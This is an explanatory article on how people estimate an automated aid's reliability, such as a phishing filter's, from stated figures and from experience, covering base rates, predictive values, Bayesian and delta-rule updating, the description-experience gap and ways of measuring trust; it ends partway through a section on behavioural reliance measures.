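# How people estimate an automated aid's reliability from experience and from stated figures

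## What an aid's reliability is and why people have to estimate it

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, an alarm or an answer, which the person may accept or reject. One example is a filter for phishing emails, which pose as notes from a bank or an employer to trick the reader into handing over a password or opening a harmful link. The filter labels each incoming email "phishing" or "legitimate", and the reader decides whether to accept the label. Other examples are a scanner that picks out suspect luggage at an airport and a chatbot that answers a factual question. All of these systems make mistakes, so anyone who uses one needs some idea of how often it is right. Psychologists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) investigate how people form that idea, how accurate it is, and what people then do.

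### Four outcomes and one percentage

An email is either phishing or legitimate, and the filter either raises an alarm or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the email is phishing and a false alarm if it is legitimate. Silence is a miss if the email is phishing and a correct rejection if it is legitimate. These terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how a detector separates signals from noise. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) uses them to sort the different percentages that designers quote for their aids.

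The plainest of those percentages is reliability, the share of all cases in which the aid is right:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / (hits + misses + false alarms + correct rejections)

"Accuracy" means the same thing as "reliability." Suppose 1,000 emails arrive and 100 are fraudulent. The filter catches 90% of the fraudulent ones (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones (its false-alarm rate).

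| | Phishing | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter raises an alarm | 90 hits | 90 false alarms | 180 |
| Filter stays silent | 10 misses | 810 correct rejections | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The filter is right about 900 emails out of 1,000, so its reliability is 90%. But the reader judges one email at a time, and the chance that the filter is right depends on whether it flagged that email. It is right about 90 of the 180 emails it flags (50%) and 810 of the 820 it doesn't (about 99%). These percentages are predictive values, meaning the chance that the aid is right given the answer it has just given. A reader who takes "90% accurate" to apply equally to both answers will greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged email is fraudulent, and slightly overestimate it for the rest.

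The reason is that legitimate emails outnumber fraudulent ones nine to one, so a tenth of the large group is as many emails as nine tenths of the small one. In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate (the share of emails that are fraudulent), Bayes' rule gives

chance that an alarm is right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

With h = 0.9, f = 0.1 and b = 0.1, this comes to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. Du and colleagues give a more extreme example, an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in a hundred holds a threat, an alarm is right only 16% of the time. It is easy to confuse the hit rate, which is the chance of an alarm given a threat, with the predictive value, which is the chance of a threat given an alarm.

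You can't tell from a reliability of 90% whether a filter catches any fraud. A filter that never raised an alarm would also be 90% reliable, because it would be right about the 900 legitimate emails and wrong about the 100 fraudulent ones.

### How much depends on the base rate

Du and colleagues built a simulated threat detector for their experiment. Like the email filter above, it was right 90% of the time. Over 50 trials it produced 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections. Its alerts were right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the filter's alerts. Nearly all of that difference comes from the base rate, because threats were present in 30% of the trials, while only 10% of the emails in the example are fraudulent.

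Ten percent is, if anything, a high estimate of the malicious share of emails. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters email for other organisations, put the share at 5.6% in 2025. At that base rate the example filter is still 90% reliable, but its alarms are right only about 35% of the time. Cloudflare also reported that the malicious share had risen 16% in a year, and a rise like that raises the proportion of alarms that are right even if the filter doesn't change.

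Real detectors show the same dependence. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected about 617,000 phishing and legitimate web pages and tested four kinds of detector on them. They set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the phishing pages, then varied how common phishing was in the test set. For the best detector, an alarm was right 97% of the time when phishing made up 24% of the pages. That fell to 86% at a base rate of 5%, 54% at 1%, and 9% at 0.05%. The detector was fairly good, since these figures imply that it wrongly flagged fewer than one legitimate page in a hundred. Several earlier systems had been tested on sets in which half the pages were phishing, and Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong published results to base rates that no deployed detector would meet. They also report precision (their word for the predictive value of an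 alarm) at a range of base rates, which a buyer would need but seldom gets.

People who sort emails unaided also have more than one accuracy. Participants in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) correctly classified 82.1% of emails overall, 88.8% of the legitimate ones and 74.7% of the phishing ones. These figures imply that nearly half of the emails they classified were phishing. If the same two rates held in an inbox with 10% phishing, overall accuracy would be about 87%, even though nobody had improved at the task. The rates might not hold, since people may look less carefully when phishing is rare. Comparing one's own overall accuracy with an aid's is therefore risky unless both were measured on the same mix of cases.

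### The estimate and its error

Perceived reliability is a person's estimate of the share of cases in which the aid is right. The person may state it, or a researcher may infer it from the person's behaviour. Estimation error is perceived reliability minus true reliability, so someone who underestimates the 90% filter at 75% has an error of −15 percentage points. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, note that perceived reliability usually differs from the actual figure.

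The subtraction only makes sense if both numbers measure the same thing. A reader who pays no attention to the filter until it raises an alarm, and finds that half the alarms are wrong, might report that the filter is right "about half the time". That estimate has an error of −40 points if compared with overall reliability, but it is exactly correct as the predictive value of an alarm. So a low estimate can reflect either a mistaken belief about the aid or an accurate belief about one of its two answers.

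An aid's true reliability is also harder to determine than the formula suggests. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, treat perceived ability as actual ability combined with error, and add that the actual ability is never known. This is less of a problem in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides in advance which answers the aid will get wrong. In an ordinary office, nobody has the full table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Phishing emails that slipped through unnoticed, for example, are almost always missing from it. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so last year's count may describe a filter's performance against frauds that are no longer used.

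### Being told and finding out

People can learn an aid's reliability by description, from a stated figure, or by experience, from watching its answers turn out right or wrong. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) drew this distinction in a study of risky choice, *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. A weather forecast or the leaflet in a packet of medicine describes the risks, but someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive or cross a busy street usually has no such description and must go by what has happened before. Hertwig and colleagues reported that description and experience can lead to dramatically different choices. The description-experience gap is a systematic difference between judgments or choices based on stated figures and those based on observed outcomes.

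People still have to estimate an aid's reliability when its maker publishes a figure, because that figure is rarely the one they want. In *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), Google wrote that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. This is a hit rate, which doesn't measure how many legitimate emails Gmail also blocks; a filter that blocked every email would score 100%. False alarms are a problem for newer filters too. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Korba and Anwar, 2026) reports that large language models working alone as phishing classifiers often flag too many legitimate emails. Supplying the models with retrieved information about the individual user cut false alarms by two thirds for one model, Llama4-Scout, an improvement that a hit rate would not show.

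Experience has a different weakness: people can use an aid without finding out whether it was right. Outcome feedback means being shown the correct answer after a case. Chen and colleagues describe experience as performing a task with a system of a given reliability. A related project, *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, defined it more narrowly, as whether users received feedback on their choices. The difference matters in practice because a reader who deletes every flagged email without opening it may use a filter for years and never discover a false alarm. The reader may discover a miss only when money disappears from an account, and may never discover it if they ignore the fraudulent email.

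### Trust and reliance

Knowing a person's estimate of an aid's reliability is not enough to predict what they will do. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person does with the aid's advice. Lee and See linked the two through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The email reader might believe that the filter is right nine times in ten, have confidence in it as a result, intend to delete whatever it flags, and then do so.

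People who trust an automated system don't always use it. Lee and See describe operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Trust also depends on more than a record of right answers. Lee and See group its sources as performance (what the automation does and how well), process (whether its workings suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliability is part of performance, so two people could agree that a filter is right 90% of the time and still trust it to different degrees, perhaps because one of them doesn't know how it works.

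Lee and See separate trust from estimated reliability, but not all researchers do. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman in which trust is the system's predicted reliability. Lee and See's separation is safer for comparing people's estimates with the truth. Du and colleagues, for example, measured trust on a line from no trust in the detector to absolute trust, and converted the mark to a number between 0 and 100. Someone who marks 70 is not claiming that the detector is right 70% of the time, so subtracting the detector's true reliability from that mark would give a number with no clear meaning.

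Some studies of alarms use "reliance" more narrowly, to mean only staying inactive while the alarm is silent, and call acting on an alarm "compliance". Du and colleagues also use the terms this way, but only when the person does not check the evidence first. In the broad sense, reliance covers both, and its opposite is overriding the aid, which means acting on one's own judgment against the aid's recommendation.

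People can go wrong by relying on an aid or by not relying on it. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Misuse usually means relying on automation when one should not, and disuse means neglecting it when it would have helped. These terms don't identify the cause, which might be a wrong estimate of the aid's reliability, too high an opinion of one's own ability, or lack of time.

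To make a reasoned choice about whether to override an aid, a person has to consider its estimated reliability, their own chance of being right, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If they misjudge the aid's reliability, they can reason correctly and still override an aid they should have followed, or follow one they should have overridden.

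## What a sound estimate would look like, and what theories of learning predict

Someone who watches a phishing filter classify nine of ten emails correctly has only weak evidence that it is 90% reliable, because a filter that is right only 75% of the time would do at least that well about one time in four. Most people also have some opinion of filters before they try one. An estimate can therefore differ from the aid's true reliability and still be the best anyone could have made. To distinguish bad reasoning from too little evidence, researchers work out what a person should have concluded from their initial beliefs and what they have seen since.

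### Treating a belief as if it were a count

The usual benchmark is the Beta-binomial model. It assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability and that its successes and errors come independently, like tosses of a biased coin. Two numbers describe the person's starting belief. The prior mean, m0, is their estimate before they see any cases, and the prior strength, n0, is the number of cases that this belief is worth. With outcome feedback on every trial, the estimate should then be

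estimate = (n0·m0 + successes) / (n0 + trials)

The "Beta" in the name refers to a family of curves that show how plausible each possible reliability is. The formula gives the mean of the curve updated with the new evidence.

Suppose a reader expects the filter to be right 70% of the time, and holds this view about as firmly as if they had seen it sort 10 emails and get 7 right. Then m0 = 0.7 and n0 = 10. The filter now gets 9 of the next 10 emails right. The reader's estimate should be (7 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 0.80, which is lower than the 90% they just observed because their earlier belief counts as much as the 10 new results. The estimate is the same whether the one error came first or last.

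It is hard to measure n0 by asking for it directly, since few people could say how many cases their opinion is worth. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) inferred it from other questions. Before each task, they asked participants how likely the AI was to answer correctly, and what their estimate would become if its next answer was right and if it was wrong. Under the model, the last two estimates should differ by 1/(n0 + 1). If someone would go from 70% up to 73% after a right answer or down to 64% after a wrong one, the gap is 9 points, so their prior is worth about 10 cases.

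Not everyone answers such questions coherently. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data using the inferred strength for 440 of the 720 combinations of participant and task, and substituted a default of 10 for another 216. A person whose opinion is worth 40 cases should move only about a quarter as far after the first outcome as that default implies. A researcher using the default would mistake this smaller update for conservatism, which means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. The original study's finding that people updated at roughly half the Bayesian rate therefore depends partly on how well it measured their priors.

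### Why an error should move a high estimate more

When the reader with an estimate of 0.80 sees one more email, the estimate should fall to 16/21, or 0.762, if the filter gets it wrong, and rise to 17/21, or 0.810, if the filter gets it right. The fall is four times the rise, even though each outcome counts as one case.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (n0 + t)

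Here the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for an error, and t is the number of outcomes seen so far, including this one. If the current estimate is 0.80, a success is 0.20 above it and an error is 0.80 below it. In general, an error should move an estimate of m by m/(1 − m) times as much as a success does, which is nine times as much at 90% and 19 times at 95%. Below 50%, a success should move the estimate more than an error does. The larger effect of errors doesn't lower the estimate over time, because an aid that is right 80% of the time produces, on average, four successes for every error.

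To show that people overweight errors, a study has to find that their estimates drop more after an error than the benchmark allows, not just more than they rise after a success. If people at 80% go down 4 points after an error and up 1 after a success, they are giving the two equal weight. If they go down 10 and up 1, they are giving errors two and a half times the weight of successes. Changes in estimates therefore can't show whether people overweight errors unless the starting point is also known.

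### Good aids underestimated, bad aids overestimated

A moderate prior also produces estimation errors, even when people learn without bias. The table shows the average estimate that the reader above (m0 = 0.7, n0 = 10) should reach for three aids.

| True reliability | Estimate after 20 trials | Estimation error | Estimate after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.83 | −7 points | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.63 | +3 points | 0.61 |
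| 30% | 0.43 | +13 points | 0.34 |

Many laboratory sessions are short enough for participants' prior expectations to affect their estimates. If participants estimate that a 90% reliable aid is 83% reliable after 20 trials, they may simply have started with a reasonable but lower expectation and not yet seen enough evidence to abandon it. The same may be true, in reverse, when they overestimate an unreliable aid.

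The direction of the error depends on the prior, though. Some researchers think people approach machines with a perfect-automation schema, the expectation that a machine is nearly always right. A reader who started at 95% with the same strength would reach about 92% after 20 average trials with the 90% filter, a slight overestimate. Researchers should therefore ask people for their prior before the first trial if they want to explain an underestimate by it.

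### A rule that never settles

Psychologists often describe learning with a simpler rule:

new estimate = m + a(outcome − m)

Here m is the current estimate and a, the learning rate, is a constant between 0 and 1. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) presents this "delta rule" and a Bayesian Beta model as rival accounts of how people judge an aid. In both, an error moves a high estimate more than a success does, in the ratio m to 1 − m. The delta rule's learning rate is fixed, but the Beta model's falls with each trial. With a prior worth 10 cases, it is 9% on the first trial, 5% on the tenth and 1% on the ninetieth.

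With a learning rate of a = 0.2, a single error lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.72, and four successes in a row bring it back only to about 0.89. The estimate changes this much even for someone who has used the aid for years. After the same error, a Bayesian whose estimate of 0.90 was based on 100 cases would lower it to 0.891.

The fixed rate produces a recency effect, in which later outcomes count for more than earlier ones. The most recent outcome makes up 20% of the estimate, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The last five together account for about two thirds. The order of outcomes therefore matters a good deal. If a person starts at 0.7 and sees nine successes and one error, they end at 0.94 when the error comes first and at 0.77 when it comes last. The Beta-binomial estimate is 0.80 in both cases.

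The timing of a researcher's question also matters. Over a long run with a 90% aid, the fixed-rate estimate averages 0.90, which is correct, but it averages 0.72 just after an error and 0.92 just after a success. A researcher who asked only after errors would conclude that people badly underestimate the aid, even though the same people would appear accurate if asked at random moments.

Giving recent outcomes more weight is a mistake only if the aid's reliability is constant. Once the filter or the attacks on it have changed, old outcomes are poor evidence of its current reliability. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary share price that jumps from around $10 to around $20. A learner with a fixed learning rate predicts the price well until the jump, but poorly just after it.

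A better learner would speed up when something seems to have changed. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* (2016), a study of people predicting numbers from a source that sometimes shifts, uses a model in which the learning rate is

a = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

where Ω is the probability that the source has just changed and τ reflects how uncertain the learner still is about it. After a surprising outcome Ω goes up, and so does the rate.

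By the same reasoning, a single error can lower a user's estimate more when the aid has been very reliable. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance before each case that the aid has changed, and that after a change every level of reliability would be equally likely. If they are sure that the unchanged aid is right 90% of the time, one error should raise the probability of a change to only about 5% and lower their estimate from 0.90 to about 0.87. If they are sure that it is right 99% of the time, the same error should raise the probability of a change to about a third and lower their estimate from 0.99 to about 0.77. A user who reacts strongly to the first mistake of a nearly perfect aid may therefore be overreacting, or may have reasonably concluded that it has broken.

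Both simple rules imply at least a small change in the estimate after every outcome, but people don't follow either rule closely. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, describe a consistent finding from tasks in which people watch draws from a source whose probability can change and estimate it after each draw: they keep the same estimate for many draws, then change it in a step, sometimes a large one. Even so, their estimates are often quite accurate.

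There is also some evidence against a fixed rate in particular. In *Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain* (2023), participants estimated probabilities in sequences of painful stimuli, and a Bayesian model with gradual forgetting fitted their estimates better than fixed-rate rules did. The best model learned how likely each stimulus was given the one before it. Someone who learned about an aid this way would detect whether its errors came in clusters, which a single percentage doesn't show. Painful stimuli are very different from email, so this is weak support for any claim about aids.

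### What a stated figure is worth

A user can put a published accuracy figure into the Beta-binomial formula by treating the maker's test cases as prior observations. Suppose the maker reports that the filter was right in 90% of 1,000 test cases, so that m0 = 0.9 and n0 = 1,000. The user then tries it on 20 emails, and it gets 14 right. The user's estimate should now be (900 + 14) / 1,020 = 0.896. Because 20 emails are few compared with 1,000, a user whose estimate dropped to 80% would seem to have given their own experience far too much weight.

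That calculation assumes that the user's emails are like the test cases. Often they aren't, and a detector's results depend heavily on the mix of cases. The bad run is also a reason to doubt this assumption. If the filter were right 90% of the time on this user's emails, the chance of 14 or fewer successes in 20 would be only about 1%.

Suppose the user starts out 90% sure that the maker's figure applies to them, and that if it doesn't, any reliability is equally likely. The probability of exactly 14 successes in 20 is 0.9% if the figure applies and 4.8% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a user who sees this result should be only about 63% sure that the figure applies, and should estimate the aid's reliability at about 0.82. The drop that looked foolish earlier is therefore close to correct for someone with a modest initial doubt.

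So n0 for a stated figure depends on the number of test cases, how far the user believes the maker, and how similar the user thinks their own cases are to the test cases. An experimenter who states an aid's accuracy and finds that participants give more weight to what they see would need to know about the last two before calling that a mistake.

### The description-experience gap in choices between gambles

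The best-known research on stated figures versus observed outcomes concerns gambles, where the experimenter knows every probability. Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two options, such as an 80% chance of winning 4 points (and otherwise nothing) or 3 points for certain. Points were worth a little money. Half the students read descriptions like this one. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one for a real payoff.

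In that example, 36% of the description group took the gamble, compared with 88% of the experience group. Across all six pairs, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. People with descriptions tended to choose as if rare outcomes (here, the 20% chance of nothing) were more likely than they were, and people with experience as if they were less likely.

Much of this comes from small samples. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues give a calculation that also applies to an aid that is wrong 10% of the time. If 1,000 people each see 20 cases, 285 will see the expected two errors, 392 will see fewer, and 323 will see more. The average across all 1,000 is two errors, but more people see too few errors than too many.

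The effect is stronger when the aid is more reliable and people try it on fewer cases. An aid that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of making no errors in 10 cases, so most people who try it that many times will see a perfect record and have no way to tell from experience that it ever fails.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a description-experience gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and much smaller when both were risky. The case with two risky options is probably more relevant to aids, because someone choosing between a filter's judgment and their own is usually choosing between two fallible options. People drew a median of 20 samples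 across the two options, and in 36% of trials at least one possible outcome never appeared in their samples.

Researchers have disputed for years whether anything besides small samples is involved. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that almost nothing else is. Prospect theory is a standard account of risky choice, which holds that people deciding from descriptions give small probabilities more weight than they should. Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the original data, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen. Most of the choices then agreed with prospect theory, at about the same rate as choices from description.

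Wulff and colleagues disagree in part, because the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data when they looked only at trials in which the observed frequencies were within 10% of the true probabilities. They aren't sure what causes the remaining gap. If experience made people underweight rare events relative to how often they had seen them, studies that estimate the weights should find underweighting, but 12 analyses found underweighting and 14 found overweighting.

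Another possible explanation is recency, the tendency to give later observations more weight. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, the second half of each person's samples predicted 75% of choices, and the first half only 59%. Wulff and colleagues confirmed the effect in studies where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, but found none where the experimenter fixed the number of samples. The fixed-rate rule implies recency in both kinds of study, so the lack of it in the second kind counts against the rule.

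Wulff and colleagues consider two explanations but find neither fully satisfying. The first is that people who choose when to stop evaluate the options after each outcome, while people with a fixed number of samples can wait until the end. Earlier research on belief updating found recency when people had to give a judgment at every step. If this explanation is right, experimenters who ask for an estimate of the aid's reliability after every trial may be partly causing the recency they measure. The second is that people tend to stop once a run of outcomes has convinced them, so the last outcomes match their choice.

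### The puzzle about rare errors

A reliable aid rarely makes errors, so research on gambles predicts that people who learn from experience will give those errors too little weight and keep using the aid as if it hardly ever failed. Much of the research on automation claims the opposite. Biswas and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say a few visible errors are enough to lower trust in an algorithm more than Bayesian updating would.

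The two claims are partly about different people. In the gambling studies, much of the apparent underweighting comes from participants who never saw the rare outcome, whereas studies of how people react to an aid's errors necessarily look at people who saw at least one. If people watched a 95% reliable aid for 10 trials and accurately reported the success rate they saw, most would see no errors and overestimate its reliability by 5 points. The rest would see an average success rate of 87.5% and underestimate its reliability by an average of 7.5 points.

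The claims are also about different quantities. In research on choice, a "weight" is something that the researcher infers from what people choose. Hertwig and colleagues are explicit that people choose "as if" a rare event were less likely, whatever probability they would give if someone asked them. Fox and Hadar separate the steps by which a true probability comes to influence a decision:

- Sampling error is the difference between the true probability and the frequency that the person happened to see.
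- Judgment error is the difference between that frequency and the probability the person states.
- Probability weighting is the difference between the stated probability and its influence on the person's choice.

Estimation error, as defined for aids, covers the first two. The third is part of deciding whether to rely on the aid, and someone could have an accurate estimate and still act as if their estimate were quite different.

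Fox and Hadar measured judgment error directly and found that it was small. They had 46 students sample from unlabelled gambles, choose between them and estimate the probabilities. The median correlation between estimated and observed probabilities was 0.97, and a typical estimate was off by 6 percentage points. The correlation was high partly because the probabilities ranged widely. Among the low-probability gambles it was 0.84, and an error of 6 points is large if the true figure is 5%.

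The most direct evidence on the puzzle comes from *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009). In the first experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20. The two options had the same expected value, and the students saw the outcomes of both after every choice. From round 51 they also estimated the chance that the gamble would lose on the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, though the gamble had lost in only about 16% of the rounds they had seen. Yet in those same rounds they took the gamble 80% of the time, as if they were underestimating the chance of a loss.

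Fifteen of the 24 students individually showed this combination, so it didn't come from averaging two kinds of people. A cautious prior would explain some of the overestimation. But if the students began by thinking that a loss was as likely as not, they would have had to give that belief as much weight as about 35 rounds of experience to reach an estimate of 27%, which seems a lot for an unlabelled button. Barron and Yechiam suggest that rare events stand out in memory and that noise in people's judgments pushes estimates of small probabilities upwards, while people base their choices on a few recent outcomes, which usually don't include the rare event.

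If the same holds for aids, a user could estimate that a filter is right 85% of the time when it is right 95% of the time, and still accept almost all of its output. The same people could then exaggerate an aid's errors and also rely on it too much, both of which have been reported. But estimates were related to choices in a second experiment, where students who gave the rare loss a higher probability tended to take the gamble less often (a correlation of −0.48).

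Barron and Yechiam also found that students took the gamble less often just after it had lost, even though they rated another loss as less likely then. Across the first experiment, they took the gamble 56% of the time just after a loss and 77% of the time otherwise, but they put the chance that it would lose next at 18% just after a loss and 28% otherwise. Israeli students questioned about a period of suicide bombings showed a similar pattern. One group reported being more cautious on the day after a fatal attack than after a quiet day, while another group rated a further attack as less likely after a fatal attack.

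If users thought about an aid in this way, their estimate of its reliability would go up after an error, which neither the Beta-binomial model nor the fixed-rate rule allows. It isn't obvious that users do think this way. Barron and Yechiam cite earlier work in which people expected the results of chance devices such as roulette wheels to even out, but expected human performance to run in streaks. After a filter makes a mistake, a user could expect it to be right next time, as if it were a chance device, or to make more mistakes, as if it were a person, and we can't tell which from research on gambles.

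## How researchers measure what people believe about an aid

Researchers can't observe a person's belief about an aid directly, so they infer it from trust ratings, from numerical estimates such as a percentage, or from what the person does with the aid's advice. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites a review that found over 30 measures of trust alone. The choice of measure matters because the same person can seem to underestimate an aid on one measure and rely on it too heavily on another.

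### Trust ratings

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how strongly they agree with a series of statements. The questionnaire in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) has six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. Researchers often average the ratings into one score, after reversing the ratings for any statements of distrust.

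A rating, like a mark on Du and colleagues' trust line, has no true value to compare it with. For example, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* used a 12-item checklist that includes the statement "The system is reliable," but no particular share of right answers corresponds to a rating of 5. Some researchers still call this kind of rating "perceived reliability." Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, measured perceived reliability as one part of a trust questionnaire.

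Ratings can still show whether people distinguish better aids from worse ones. Lee and See call this "resolution", and use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of a tool for judging weather hazards in flight, predicted that trust would rise with the tool's accuracy. Average trust was 4.02 with the baseline version, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. Participants may not have noticed the improvement from moderate to high support, or they may have thought the tool was already good enough, and the ratings fit either explanation.

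Trust ratings also reflect more than perceived accuracy. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, they correlated strongly with how usable people found the system. An aid with a clearer screen might therefore get higher trust ratings without being more accurate.

### Numeric estimates

Researchers can compare the answer to a numeric question with the aid's actual accuracy. The questionnaire with the six trust statements also asks, "Approximately, how accurate do you think the AI is?" In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) studied people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face, helped by a simulated recognition system. They asked participants to estimate, from 0 to 100%, the accuracy of the system, of the average human and of themselves. It is useful to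 ask about the system's accuracy and the person's own on the same scale because the decision to override the system depends on both.

The correct answer depends on how the question is worded. "How many of the last 20 emails did the filter get right?" is a retrospective question, and the correct answer is the number the person saw. "What is the chance that the filter will get the next email right?" calls for a prediction, which researchers usually compare with the aid's true reliability. Someone who saw the filter get 18 of 20 emails right should answer 18 to the first question. If they hold the moderate prior from the earlier example, they should answer 83% to the second.

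The retrospective question, about how accurate the aid has been, mainly tests memory, so it measures what Fox and Hadar call judgment error. Answers to the next-case question, about whether the aid will be right next time, also depend on the person's prior, any suspicion that the aid has changed, and how difficult the next email looks if it is already on the screen. "How accurate is the AI?" could mean either, and different participants may read it differently.

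Asking for percentages can also distort the results. People favour round numbers, so someone who thinks an aid is right "nearly always" may choose between 95% and 100%. Some people also use 50% to mean "I don't know". If a tenth of participants do this and the rest average 80%, the group's average is 77%. The group then appears to slightly underestimate an 80% aid, even though the participants who gave real estimates were accurate on average.

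The top of the scale causes a similar problem when an aid is very reliable. The recognition system in Carragher and colleagues' first experiment was right 97.6% of the time, so people could overestimate it by at most 2.4 percentage points but underestimate it by almost any amount. Careless or random answers will therefore pull the mean down. They affect the median less, and a plot of individual answers shows whether most people's estimates were too low or only a few were far too low.

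### Paying for accurate estimates

Participants have little reason to think hard about an unpaid estimate, so economists often pay for accuracy. A scoring rule sets the payment so that people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. One common rule pays 1 − (outcome − estimate)² dollars, where the outcome is 1 if the aid's next answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For someone who believes that the chance is 70%, reporting 70% earns an average of

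1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = $0.79

Participants who believe the aid is right 70% of the time can expect to earn the most, an average of $0.79, by reporting 70%. Reporting 50% or 90% instead lowers that average by only four cents, to $0.75. A report of 50% also guarantees $0.75 whether or not the aid is right, which may tempt people who dislike risk.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* proposes a way to avoid that temptation. Participants win a fixed prize if the penalty for their error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and a smaller prize otherwise. A better estimate raises the chance of winning the larger prize without changing its size, so in theory people should report honestly whatever their attitude to risk.

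In practice, many participants don't report their beliefs truthfully. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that telling people about the incentives led to more false reports, which tended towards the centre of the scale. Their working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported an error rate above 40% when participants had full information about the incentives, and found that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, so it doesn't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

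A report that moves from 90% towards the centre looks exactly like an underestimate, which is a serious problem for research on reliable aids. Plain unpaid questions may work about as well as elaborate payment schemes. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison of the two by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which the schemes' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

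### Asking after every case

Researchers who ask for an estimate of the aid's reliability after every case get a detailed record of learning, but the questions may change what people notice. People who know the question is coming have a reason to keep a tally, and with a reliable aid, the errors are the easiest thing to count. Researchers could test this directly by having two groups use the same aid and questioning one group after every case and the other only at the end.

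Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, varied how much work people did on each error. In their first experiment, 107 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated system had marked human faces. The system was correct on 80% of the images in every round. One group only said whether each image was marked correctly, while the other also redrew the boxes around the faces when the system was wrong. After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy without counting.

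Honeycutt and colleagues expected the corrections to make errors more memorable. They write in their introduction that people who made corrections thought the system was significantly less accurate, but they report in their results section that the difference was not significant (p = 0.050). This is weak evidence that attention to errors lowers estimates, and even weaker evidence about the effect of questioning, since both groups answered the same questions.

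Estimates also fell between the first round and the third, although the system's accuracy stayed the same. Repeated questioning probably doesn't explain this by itself, because participants in the two later experiments, which used text instead of images, thought the system was improving when its accuracy was constant. If people have to move a slider to report a new estimate, an unchanged report may mean only that they didn't bother to move it.

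### What people do with the advice

The simplest behavioural measure is how often people agree with the aid. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines this and a stricter alternative:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the aid / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the aid / decisions on which the person and the aid first disagreed

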